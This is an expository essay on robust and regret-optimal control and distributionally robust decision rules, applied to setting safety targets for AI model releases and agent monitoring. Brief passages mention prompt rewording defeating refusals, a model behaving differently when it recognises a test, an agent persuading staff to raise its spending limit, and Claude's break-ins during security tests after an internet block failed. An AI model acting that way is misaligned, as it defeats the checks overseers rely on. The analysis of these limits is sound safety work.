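The small-gain theorem can be much too conservative when the errors have a known structure, such as when each belongs to a separate component. Suppose a chemical plant has a heater and a pump. One unit of error in the pump's output adds 10 units to the heater's input, while one unit of error in the heater's output adds only 0.1 units to the pump's input. Going once around the loop multiplies a signal by 10 × 0.1 = 1 and by both components' relative errors, so the plant stays stable if both errors are below 100%. But the theorem uses the largest gain, which is 10, so it guarantees stability only for errors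 below 10%. The limit is lower because the theorem also allows for errors that mix the two components, such as a heater signal that leaks straight into the pump's output, even if the plant's construction makes this impossible.

Engineers can often correct for this by changing units. If they measure the pump's signals in units a tenth as large, both gains become 1 and the theorem guarantees the full 100%. In larger systems, finding the exact tolerance is NP-hard in general, so no fast method can work in every case unless P equals NP. In practice, engineers calculate two bounds. The best change of units they can find gives an error size the system certainly tolerates, and a search for a harmful error gives a size it doesn't.

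To design a controller with such a guarantee, engineers have to choose the controller and the units together. The usual method, DK-iteration, improves each in turn. If it succeeds, the guarantee holds, but if it fails, a suitable controller might still exist. In Liu and Seiler's simplest example, a small system with a known equation, the calculation took about 50 seconds per design target on a laptop, compared with 0.32 seconds when they ignored model error.

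### Comparing a controller with one that knows the future

Control theorists have also developed a regret version of these methods. In *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021) compare a controller with a clairvoyant one that knows every future disturbance. A clairvoyant drone pilot, for example, could move upwind before a gust arrived. Their method minimises the largest difference in loss between the two controllers, per unit of disturbance energy. In the release example's terms, each sequence of disturbances is a state of the world, and the clairvoyant controller's loss is B(s), the lowest achievable in that state. H-infinity design instead compares the controller's loss with zero, even for disturbances that no controller could have handled well.

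Sabag and colleagues tested the designs on standard models of real systems. These are their results for a helicopter:

| Controller | Average cost | Worst-case cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 0.40 | 89.9 | 0 |
| H2 (average cost) | **1.09** | 311 | 221 |
| H-infinity (worst case) | 131 | **131** | 131 |
| Regret-optimal | 71.9 | 161 | **72.3** |

The H2 controller has the lowest average cost, but its worst-case cost is 2.4 times the minimum. The H-infinity controller has the lowest worst-case cost, but its average cost is 120 times the minimum. The regret-optimal controller has the lowest regret and a worst-case cost only 23% above the minimum, but its average cost is 66 times the minimum. Sabag and colleagues describe regret-optimal controllers as generally close to the best on both average and worst-case cost. This held for a randomly generated system, where the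 average cost was only about 6% above the minimum, but not for the helicopter, or for a chemical reactor on which the average cost was 13 times the minimum.

The helicopter figures suggest why. The regret-optimal controller's average cost exceeds the clairvoyant controller's by 71.5, almost as much as its largest regret of 72.3. It therefore seems to fall about as far short under ordinary disturbances as under the worst ones. When the only objective is to minimise the largest regret, reducing regret elsewhere does not improve the result.

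In *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, Polatov and Sabag (2026) extended the method to systems with a limited number of states, such as a shop deciding how much stock to order. They simulated demand that switched between two rates three units apart, and compared policies designed for average cost, the worst case and regret. The average-cost policy assumed sales of 5 units per period.

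| Low and high demand | Average-cost policy | Worst-case policy | Regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | **19.0** | 57.5 | 39.9 |
| 8 and 11 | 45.2 | 51.4 | **38.5** |
| 16 and 19 | 113.0 | **72.2** | 82.0 |

The figures are total costs, with later costs discounted. The average-cost policy was far cheaper when its assumption was roughly right and far more expensive when demand was three times as high. The regret policy was never the most expensive, and it was the cheapest in the middle case. It does not need a forecast of average demand, but it takes much more computation. The shop has 40 stock levels and 24 possible demands. An ordinary policy must cover 40 situations, while this regret policy, which is measured against a benchmark given the next two periods of demand, must cover 40² × 24², or about 920,000.

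Regret of this kind measures the loss that comes from not knowing the future, so better forecasts reduce it. Liu and Seiler (2026), in *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers*, prove that the lowest achievable regret falls towards zero as a controller gets information from further ahead, such as a wind turbine's laser measurements of approaching wind. The worst-case cost also falls, but only to that of the clairvoyant controller, which for the helicopter would still be 89.9. A limit on regret can therefore be achievable when the same limit on worst-case cost is not, but people may suffer just as much from an unavoidable loss.

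Most regret-optimal designs assume that the equation is exactly right. Liu and Seiler (2023) tested one on a model of a car's suspension. It worked well when the hydraulic actuator behaved as expected, but the car sometimes kept bouncing when it didn't. In *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, Liu and Seiler (2025) measured how much the guarantee weakens when it must cover such errors in a system with one variable. The guaranteed regret per unit of disturbance energy was 0.88 if the equation was exact, and about 14 if the controller had to handle a wide range of equations while the clairvoyant benchmark was given the true one. The second figure was slightly too low near one end of the range, because the calculation used an approximation.

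All these designs consider individual disturbances, but *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) limits expected regret over a set of probability distributions.

### What carries over to language models

There is no equation for the whole system made up of a language model, its users, the tools they connect to it and the people its outputs affect. The model alone does have an equation in a sense, since its weights determine how likely it is to produce each output. But nobody can use a few measured numbers to describe a fraudster with a chatbot, as engineers can for a drone in a gust.

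The lack of an agreed error set is a bigger obstacle. A developer might try to cover every rewording of its test prompts, every way to retrain the model for less than $10,000, or every tool that a customer could connect. To use the small-gain theorem, the developer would also need to measure the size of each change in a way that bounds its effect. An error of 0.1 in the drone's growth factor has a predictable and limited effect. But changing a few words in a prompt can turn a language model's refusal into a full answer, and researchers have no general measure under which small changes to the input reliably have small effects on harm.

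Testing does not fill this gap. Engineers find an upper bound on the error a system can tolerate by searching for an error that causes harm, and a lower bound by proof. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is like the search. It can show that a model is unsafe under some conditions, but finding no failures doesn't limit how much danger could remain. Venkataraman and Seiler improved their fragile controllers by adding random perturbations during training, and developers can similarly train a model against many kinds of attack. This probably makes failures rarer, but it doesn't prove that the model will resist an attack nobody has tried.

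Some researchers have adapted the structure of control theory without its guarantees. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues build guardrails for AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as making purchases. They begin with a failure set, the outcomes the agent must avoid. For a shopping agent, the failure set could be any bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. The safe set contains every situation from which some course of action avoids failure permanently. If living costs are $2,000, a user with $2,500 and an $800 payment that nobody can cancel is already outside the safe set, even though the balance is still above $2,000.

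The guardrail has a monitor, which estimates how close each proposed action would eventually bring the agent to failure, and a fallback policy, which replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. Most guardrails only block dangerous actions, but Pandya and colleagues argue that blocking can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. In simulations of driving and online shopping, their guardrails did better than blocking on both safety and task performance.

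The monitor is a small language model trained by trial and error, and nobody has proved a limit on its mistakes. It also treats its best guess about the world as correct. Pandya and colleagues note that a worst-case version would require every state consistent with the agent's information to be safe. An agent that did not know whether the $800 payment was pending would have to assume that it was, and with enough uncertainty, almost no action would pass.

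Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software meets a specification, also depends on exact definitions. A developer can prove that a payment program never sends more than $100 a day, because both the program and the rule are precise. To prove that a model never helps with a biological attack, the developer would need a precise definition of "help" that covers anything the model could write and anything a reader could do with it.

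A developer could instead learn about the dangers during use, as Ho's controller learns the system's growth factor. But that controller learns only when the system is away from its target, and it may need one large deviation before it knows enough to prevent more. Ho also shows that a limit on regret does not limit the peak size of that deviation. Learning from failures is reasonable for harms that society can absorb and correct, such as rude answers or small billing errors, but not for a pandemic.

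The small-gain theorem carries over better than the rest, because it needs only a limit on the size of the error, not an equation for it. A developer can treat the language model as the unknown part and limit its effects from outside. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and someone checks the account every week, it can spend at most $700 between checks, whatever the model does. The developer doesn't have to know how the model works or estimate how likely it is to misbehave.

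This argument holds only if the limit covers every route to harm and nobody removes it. Claude's break-ins during security tests were possible because one such limit, the block on internet access, had failed. An agent might also persuade an employee to raise its spending limit. Such limits also make an agent less useful, since one that can spend only $100 a day cannot book most international flights. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce any such limit, because whoever runs the model controls the software around it.

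## Can a target cover many probability estimates at once?

A regulator who trusts no single estimate of a catastrophe's probability may still be confident that the true figure lies within some range. Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to make decisions with such a range. The chooser starts with an ambiguity set, which contains every probability distribution that might be the true one. For each option, the chooser finds the largest expected loss under any distribution P in the set, then picks the option for which this figure is smallest:

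Worst expected loss of a = max over P in the set of Σₛ P(s) · L(a, s)

A safety target of this kind would limit the worst expected loss across a set of probability estimates. Reviewers who disagree about the probabilities could all accept the result if the set includes each of their estimates.

If the set contains only one distribution, the worst expected loss is the expected loss under that distribution. It becomes the worst-case loss if the set contains every distribution over the listed states, because the worst distribution then puts all its weight on the most harmful state. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) presents the method as a blend of the two. In the earlier release example, the method selects full release when the chance of danger is 10%, restricted release when it ranges from 5% to 40%, and holding back when it ranges from 0% to 100%.

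Decision theorists know this rule as maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. It permits a common pattern of choice that Savage's axioms rule out. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or blue. No single probability can explain this, because red and blue would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. But someone who thinks red could be anywhere from 40% to 60% of the second urn, and judges each bet by its worst case, will treat either colour as having a 40% chance. A defender of expected loss would call this a mistake and average over the possible proportions to get 50% for both urns.

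### Moments, divergences and distances

A moment set contains every distribution with certain averages, such as a given mean and variance. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 to work out how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. Moment sets can be very broad. A normally distributed quantity is five or more standard deviations from its mean less than one time in a million, but for some distributions with the same mean and variance this happens 4% of the time.

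The other common sets contain every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of an estimate. Divergence sets measure distance by how much more or less probability each outcome gets. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that with some divergences, including the widely used Kullback-Leibler divergence, if the estimate gives an outcome zero probability, so does every distribution in the set. A type of incident that is missing from the data then counts as impossible, however large the radius.

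Wasserstein sets avoid this problem. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, so moving 1% of the probability by 10 units takes as much work as moving 10% of it by 1 unit. The set can therefore include outcomes that nobody has observed, but someone has to decide how far apart any two outcomes are.

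Each of these sets usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer can't check them one at a time. For many sets, mathematicians can replace the search for the worst distribution with an equivalent problem that has only a few unknowns. With a Wasserstein set around some data, the computer can apply a penalty for each unit of distance that a data point moves. For a given penalty rate, it finds where to move each point so that the loss minus the penalty is highest, averages these values, and adds the rate times the set's radius. The lowest total over all penalty rates is the worst expected loss. This is fast if the loss function is simple enough for the computer to find where to move each point.

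*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Confidence Bands for Probability Density Functions* (2019) reports that standard software can usually solve problems with moment sets efficiently, and that problems with distance-based sets tend to be harder. However, problems with moment sets that go beyond means and variances are generally NP-hard. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops efficient approximations for combining several sets of different types. A developer choosing among three ways to release a model has few options to compare, so the main obstacle is writing down the loss function.

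### Expected shortfall as a worst case

Expected shortfall, which banking regulators use, is the average loss in the worst share β of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, under one estimated distribution. It is also the highest expected loss over an ambiguity set containing every distribution that multiplies each outcome's estimated probability by at most 1/β. The worst distribution in this set multiplies the probabilities of the most harmful outcomes by 1/β until they add up to 100%, and gives all other outcomes zero. Those harmful outcomes had a total probability of β in the original distribution, so the expected loss under the new one equals the expected shortfall.

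Suppose the estimated probabilities are 90% for no loss, 8% for a loss of 10 and 2% for a loss of 100. If β is 5%, each probability can be up to 20 times its estimate. The worst distribution then gives the loss of 100 a probability of 40% and the loss of 10 the remaining 60%, for an expected loss of 46. Averaging over the worst 5% of outcomes under the original estimates gives the same answer, since (2 × 100 + 3 × 10) ÷ 5 = 46. Likewise, the banks' 2.5% measure covers cases where the chance of severe losses is up to 40 times the estimate.

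Every coherent risk measure that meets a technical requirement also equals the worst expected loss over some ambiguity set. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions, one of which is that a position that always loses at least as much as another never counts as less risky.

### When the radius decides the answer

For a rare catastrophe, misjudging the probability by a given factor can affect the expected loss very differently from misjudging it by a given amount. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, a developer estimates its probability at 1 in 100,000, and no other outcome causes any loss. The expected loss is 0.1 units. If the true probability could be up to 40 times the estimate, the worst expected loss is 4 units.

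Now suppose instead that the developer may have put up to 0.001 of the total probability on the wrong outcomes. This set uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the worst distribution, all 0.001 of the misplaced probability belongs to the catastrophe, which raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.00101. The worst expected loss is therefore 10.1. In general, for a radius r, it is

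r × largest possible loss + (1 − r) × average loss in the worst share (1 − r) of outcomes

Here the first term is 10 and the second is 0.1.

| Probability that may be misplaced | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

With a radius of 0.001, the developer's estimate hardly affects the worst expected loss. Further research that lowered the estimate to 1 in 10 million would reduce that loss only from 10.1 to about 10.0. Under a limit of 1, the original model would pass with a radius of 0.00005 but fail with a radius of 0.0001.

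A critic could fairly object that, in this example, the method mostly replaces an argument about the probability of catastrophe with an argument about the radius. But the calculation also shows how accurate the evidence has to be, because nobody can apply a limit of 1 here without ruling out errors of about 1 in 10,000.

### A bound for losses that change gradually

With a Wasserstein set, the effect of an error depends on how quickly the loss changes from one outcome to the next. A loss function has a Lipschitz constant K if moving the outcome by a distance d changes the loss by at most K × d. Suppose the true distribution is within a radius r of the estimate. It is then possible to turn the estimate into the true distribution by moving amounts of probability m₁, m₂, … over distances d₁, d₂, …, where the total work, Σ mᵢdᵢ, is at most r. Each move raises the expected loss by at most K ×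 mᵢdᵢ, so together they raise it by at most K × r:

True expected loss ≤ estimated expected loss + r × K

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this is the tightest possible bound if the outcomes have no upper or lower limits and the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards.

In the earlier ransomware model, 10 criminal groups caused about $102 million of damage a year, or about $10.2 million each. If only the number of groups is uncertain, K is $10.2 million per group. A radius of two groups raises the bound by about $20 million, to about $122 million.

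The bound doesn't help if the loss can jump, as it can when a small change to a prompt gets past a model's refusal. In that case no finite K exists, and even a tiny radius can allow a large increase in expected loss, because it still lets a lot of probability move a very short distance.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe a stricter kind of Wasserstein set, in which each data point can move no farther than a fixed distance. Minimising the worst expected loss over this set is equivalent to adversarial training, in which developers train a neural network on inputs altered to make it fail. The equivalence assumes that developers find the worst alteration of each input, but for a large network they can usually only search for a bad one.

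### Choosing the radius

With enough relevant data, a developer can choose the radius statistically. If the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that the worst expected loss is at least as high as the true expected loss for every option at once. Kuhn and colleagues describe a critical rate at which the radius should shrink as data accumulate, proportional to 1/√N for N observations. At that rate, halving the radius takes four times as much data. If the radius shrinks faster, the set adds little protection compared with sampling error, while if it shrinks more slowly, the choice of set affects the result more than the noise in the data does.

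Showing that a catastrophe is rare takes a lot of data. If N independent trials produce no catastrophe, a developer can be 95% confident that the probability per trial is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If the target limits the probability of a catastrophe during a year of public use, each trial is a year of public use, and no developer can run thousands of those before a release.

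These guarantees also assume that the data come from the conditions in which people will use the system. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of research on policy choice, notes that standard minimax methods assume that the population sampled is the same as the one the policy affects, although some recent work relaxes this. The assumption is poor for AI, because attackers change their methods after a release and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

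The total variation and Wasserstein distances both obey the triangle inequality, so the required radius has two parts:

Distance from test data to deployment ≤ sampling error + distance from test conditions to deployment

More testing under the same conditions reduces only the sampling error. A developer could estimate the remaining error by comparing its predictions for earlier models with what happened after their release. But this error may be larger for a more capable model, and nobody can measure it before release.

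Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call predictions "wild" when they are often accurate but their largest possible error is far greater than their typical error. They describe the predictions of modern machine learning as wild. For such predictions, a radius large enough to cover the largest error makes the guarantee useless, and a radius based on the typical error gives no guarantee. Choosing the radius therefore becomes a judgement about how cautious to be. A developer that could choose the radius could meet any limit above its own estimate, so a regulator would have to set the radius as well as the limit.

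### Regret over an ambiguity set

Distributionally robust regret compares an option with what someone would choose if they knew the true distribution but not the true state. An option's regret under each distribution in the set is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any option under that distribution. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Kurtz and van Parys warn that this choice can give less protection in the worst case than trusting the best estimate. Suppose a company is choosing between basic and intensive monitoring of an AI system. Basic monitoring costs nothing, but the company loses 100 if there is an attack. Intensive monitoring costs 20 and reduces the loss from an attack to 40. The company's best estimate of the chance of an attack is 35%, and it considers anything from 5% to 60% possible.

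| Monitoring | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 35% | Expected loss at 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 35 | 60 | **16** |
| Intensive | 22 | **34** | **44** | 17 |

A company that trusts its best estimate would choose intensive monitoring, as would one that minimises its worst expected loss. A company that minimises its largest regret would choose basic monitoring, because intensive monitoring would waste 17 units if attacks turned out to be unlikely. But basic monitoring is worse both at the best estimate and at the top of the range.

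Kurtz and van Parys found the same pattern when choosing a location for a service hub, where the cost was the square of each customer's distance from it. In their example, the location that minimised regret had a higher worst expected cost than the location based on the best estimate, at every radius. Regret has an advantage if customers could be arbitrarily far away, because the worst expected cost is then infinite for any location, while the smallest achievable maximum regret is the square of the radius. But the location that achieves it is the one based on the best estimate, so minimising regret gives the company no extra protection. Regret problems are also often intractable, even when the version without uncertainty is easy to solve.

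Kurtz and van Parys propose a different measure, adversarial regret. At a given radius, it is an option's worst expected loss minus the lowest worst expected loss that any option could achieve. It doesn't depend on how well the option does under favourable distributions. Their method, GARO, searches for an option whose adversarial regret is small at every radius, so the chooser doesn't have to pick a radius.

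Suppose the company's best estimate is 10% instead, and a larger radius raises the top of the range, eventually to 100%. Intensive monitoring has its largest adversarial regret when there is no uncertainty about the estimate. Its expected loss is then 24, which is 14 more than that of basic monitoring. Basic monitoring has its largest regret, 40, when the range reaches 100%, so GARO chooses intensive monitoring. But if the company measures the excess loss as a percentage of the lowest achievable loss, the largest excess is 140% for intensive monitoring and 67% for basic monitoring, so GARO chooses basic monitoring. The company therefore doesn't have to pick a radius, but it still has to decide how to measure the excess.

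GARO also can't guarantee a small excess, since there may be no option that does well at every radius. It doesn't limit harm directly either. Intensive monitoring has the lowest possible loss if an attack is certain, but that loss is still 60.

### Decisions from prediction sets

Some machine learning systems give a set of likely outcomes instead of a probability for each one. Conformal prediction can produce such sets from almost any model. It uses past cases that the model was not trained on to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true outcome in, for example, 95% of cases. Its guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning any order of the cases is equally likely.

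A simple way to use a prediction set is to choose the action with the smallest worst loss inside it. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that this ignores everything outside the set, even a catastrophe. They treat the guarantee as an ambiguity set that contains every distribution with at least 1 − α of its probability inside the prediction set. The worst of these puts 1 − α on the most harmful outcome inside. It puts the remaining α on the most harmful outcome outside, if that is worse. This gives

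Worst expected loss = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term is zero if the worst outcome is inside the set.

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and a monitor predicts its outcome with α = 5%.

| Decision | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside the set | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent proceed | **1** | 10,000 | 501 |
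| Ask a person to check | 20 | 100 | **24** |

Under the simple rule, the agent would proceed, while under Wang and Dobriban's rule it would ask a person to check. The two rules agree only if α is below about 0.2%. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, Wang and Dobriban's method reduced critical mistakes, especially where errors outside the set were very severe.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor could be wrong about every dangerous request and still meet the guarantee. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule by assuming that the guarantee holds for each type of case separately. They acknowledge that this is generally impossible when cases vary continuously. In practice, they apply the rule to sets that have only the average guarantee, and rely on experiments to show that the rule helps.

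Outcomes can also depend on the action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a separate prediction set for each action, and studies what guarantee these sets need to justify choosing the action with the best worst case. The outcome of a release decision also depends on which option the developer chooses, but the developer can observe only the outcome of that option.

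## What does minimising the largest regret recommend?

Minimax regret suits someone who has no reliable probabilities but does not want to plan only for the worst case. It works well for choices such as which of two drugs to prescribe, where each mistake does limited harm and researchers can run enough tests. For catastrophic risks, it tends to require far more testing than anyone can do, or to lead to much the same choice as a limit on worst-case harm.

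### The case for the rule

Manski began applying Savage's rule to medical treatments and public policies in the early 2000s. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) accepts that minimising expected loss is compelling for someone with credible probabilities, but statisticians have never agreed on how to choose those probabilities. The worst-case rule and minimax regret don't need them. Manski calls the worst-case rule intentionally ultra-conservative and prefers minimax regret, which is meant to keep the choice near the best option in every state.

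Regret also counts both kinds of mistake, adopting something worse and rejecting something better. Medical researchers usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is. Manski's example is an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received it, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The researchers reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski objects that this test favoured standard care, which had no good record. Larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, but a trial of 199 patients was too small to show that.

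A developer that withholds a model until tests establish its safety is making a similar choice, and may be right to if releasing a dangerous model is much worse than withholding a safe one. The economist Aleksey Tetenov's version of the rule represents this difference by multiplying the regret from wrongly adopting something by a weight K. The usual 5% test is the best rule only if K is about 100, according to the formulas Opocher gives for this version. A developer that used such a test would be treating each unit of loss from wrongly releasing a model as about 100 times as important as a unit of loss from wrongly withholding one.

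### How much testing a regret limit requires

When a test decides between two options, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly times the cost of doing so, as noted earlier. To derive this, take a state where option A is better than option B, and let e be the probability that the test results lead to B. The expected loss is then (1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B), while the lowest available loss is L(A). The difference is

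Regret = (1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B) − L(A) = e × [L(B) − L(A)]

Choosing the wrong option matters more as the difference between the options grows, but the difference also becomes easier to detect. The largest regret therefore occurs when the difference is intermediate.

Suppose two options each either succeed or fail, with success rates that differ by d. If a researcher tests each option once, picks the one that succeeded and tosses a coin if they tie, the chance of picking the worse option is (1 − d)/2. Regret is d(1 − d)/2, which is largest when d is 50 percentage points, so even a single test of each option limits regret to 12.5 points.

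With n tests per option, the observed difference in success rates is roughly normally distributed around d. Its standard deviation σ is at most 1/√(2n), which it reaches when both success rates are near 50%. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and let h = d/σ. The chance of picking the worse option is Φ(−h), so

Regret = d × Φ(−h) = σ × h × Φ(−h)

The product h × Φ(−h) is never more than about 0.17, which it reaches when h is about 0.75. This gives

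Maximum regret ≈ 0.17 × 1/√(2n) ≈ 0.12/√n

The researcher needs about 145 tests per option to bring maximum regret down to one percentage point, because √n must be about 12. Manski and Tetenov get the same figure from an exact calculation in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015). In the worst state, the success rates differ by about 4.4 points and the researcher picks the worse option about 23% of the time.

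A researcher who used the 5% test instead would need 3,488 tests per option for the same guarantee, because the test often rejects a new treatment that is moderately better. In a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients, the investigators accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is a regret of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov later calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret to that level in every state, even after allowing for a common side effect of the surgery.

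The smaller trial would be much less reliable at showing which treatment is better. It only limits the average loss from being wrong, over all the results the trial could have produced. Opocher points out that such a guarantee does not apply to the loss from the particular results a researcher gets.

### When a mistake could be catastrophic

The calculation above measures loss as a failure rate, so the largest possible loss is 1. If a failure causes a loss of M, every loss and regret figure is multiplied by M. Keeping maximum regret below a limit ε then takes about 0.0145 × (M/ε)² tests per option.

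| Largest loss ÷ regret limit | Tests needed per option |
|---|---|
| 100 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 14,500 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 million | 14 billion |

The catastrophe must also be a real possibility in each test, which is a severe problem for any method of testing for rare events.

These figures allow for states in which both options fail about half the time, though nobody expects a released model to cause a catastrophe that often. If the developer knew that neither option fails in more than 1% of tests, the 1.4 million would fall to about 57,000. But the developer would first need evidence that failures are that rare, and the rule was attractive mainly because it doesn't require estimating how likely danger is.

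Running more tests also doesn't reduce the regret from uses that the tests don't represent. Manski and Tetenov show that if a trial leaves out a share κ of the population, the bound on maximum regret rises by κ × M. Suppose 1% of a model's uses are unlike anything its developer tested, and the largest loss, M, is 10,000 units. The untested uses then raise the bound by 100 units, however many tests the developer runs.

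*How Much to Experiment* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) studies experiments on some members of a population, after which everyone else gets whichever option did better. A staged release of an AI model is similar, since its early users bear some of the risk. If the difference between the two options has no known limit, maximum regret is infinite for every size of experiment, so minimising it does not determine how many people to test. If there is a limit, the best sample size depends heavily on it. In one example with 500 people, the best sample falls from 100 to 56 to 24 as the largest possible difference rises from 1 to 3 to 10. The sample shrinks because a large difference is easy to detect and half of the participants receive the worse option.

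Kawato and Sakaguchi therefore ask which sample sizes are never sensible. With two options, they find that an experiment on more than a third of the population always has higher regret than one on exactly a third. This result holds without a limit on the difference, but it doesn't rule out any smaller experiment.

### When regret is the same as worst-case harm

If the loss counts only harm and holding the model back causes none, maximum regret equals worst-case harm, as shown earlier. The same limit on either therefore allows the same releases. Minimising either would mean holding the model back unless another option was certain to be harmless.

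The two measures are also close whenever the best option in each state has only a small loss. If B(s), the lowest loss available in state s, is never more than b, each regret is at most b below the corresponding loss. An option's maximum regret M(a) and worst-case loss W(a) then satisfy

W(a) − b ≤ M(a) ≤ W(a)

If a release could cause a loss of 1 billion units and the best option never loses more than 1 million, the release's maximum regret is within 0.1% of its worst-case loss. Maximum regret is therefore a distinct target from worst-case loss only when forgone benefits or unavoidable harms are large compared with the catastrophe.

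Suppose that in the earlier release example, restricted release forgoes 20 units of benefit and holding back forgoes 50, whether or not the model is dangerous, and that the rest of each loss is harm. If only harm counts, the maximum regrets are 100 for full release, 40 for restricted release and 0 for holding back. If benefits count fully, restricted release has the lowest maximum regret. The choice switches from holding back to restricted release once a unit of forgone benefit counts for more than half a unit of harm. Two regulators could agree on every fact and on using minimax regret, but disagree about the release because they value benefits differently.

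Some harms are unavoidable because holding a model back can also cause harm. A model that finds security flaws could help attackers, but withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws they could have fixed. The regulator's choice of baseline determines whether harm from rivals' models also counts as unavoidable.

Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show that this view makes the loss harder to measure. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 60% to 70%. It might save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or save 40% and kill 30%. A trial can't distinguish these cases, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. If causing a death is 1.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one, the treatment's net benefit is 10 points in the first case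 and 40 − 1.5 × 30 = −5 points in the second.

A doctor who minimised the largest regret would give the treatment, since the regret is at most 5 points with it and 10 without it. But a doctor who wanted to do no worse than treating nobody would withhold it. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a heart procedure, their recommendations varied substantially with the weight they put on causing harm and with the policy they used for comparison.

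### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

Suppose the developer in the release example gets a fourth option, a costly defence programme. Its loss is 90 if the model is safe, because the money is wasted, and 0 if the model is dangerous.

| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Maximum regret without programme | Maximum regret with programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
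| Restricted release | 20 | 60 | **20** | 60 |
| Holding back | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |
| Defence programme | 90 | 0 | – | 90 |

The programme's own maximum regret is too high for the developer to choose it. But its availability lowers the best achievable loss in the dangerous state from 50 to 0, which adds 50 to every other option's regret there. The developer therefore switches from restricted release to holding back, although neither option's losses have changed. Under a limit of 30 on maximum regret, restricted release would have passed before the programme became available, but no option would pass afterwards.

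A new option can also push the choice the other way. Suppose that instead of the programme, the developer could release the model with no safeguards, gaining 60 if it is safe and losing 200 if it is dangerous. The maximum regrets would be 60 for full release, 80 for restricted release, 110 for holding back and 150 for release without safeguards, so the developer would choose full release. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. A company that writes its own list of options could exploit this, so a regulator that set a regret limit would also have to control the list.

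Adding an option changes the regrets of the existing options only if the new one is the best in some state. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, note that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state leaves all the other regrets unchanged. People's choices, however, can change when such an option is added. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of people took a good pen instead of $6, but 46% took it when they were also offered an ugly pen that hardly anyone wanted.

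The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a condition now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In reply, Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, argues that breaking the condition matters only if it leads to worse outcomes. That is a reasonable defence for a planner with a fixed list of options, but it doesn't help a regulator whose list comes from the company it regulates.

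Milnor's 1951 comparison found the same flaw in minimax regret, but every other rule it covered also failed some attractive condition. One such condition is that the choice should stay the same if every option's loss changes by the same amount in one state. Suppose a government measure reduces the loss from a dangerous model by 30, whatever the developer does. In the original three-option example, someone who minimises the worst-case loss would switch from holding back to restricted release. Every regret would stay the same, so someone who minimises the largest regret would not switch.

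Later theorists, including Takashi Hayashi in 2008 and Jörg Stoye in 2011, accepted that regret depends on the list of options and worked out which conditions it satisfies. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that they had to replace a single ranking of all options with a function that gives the choice from each possible list. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), Stoye used a weaker form of Chernoff's condition, under which new options must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is still best or tied for best. The defence programme is strictly best in the dangerous state, so adding it can change the choice without breaking this condition.

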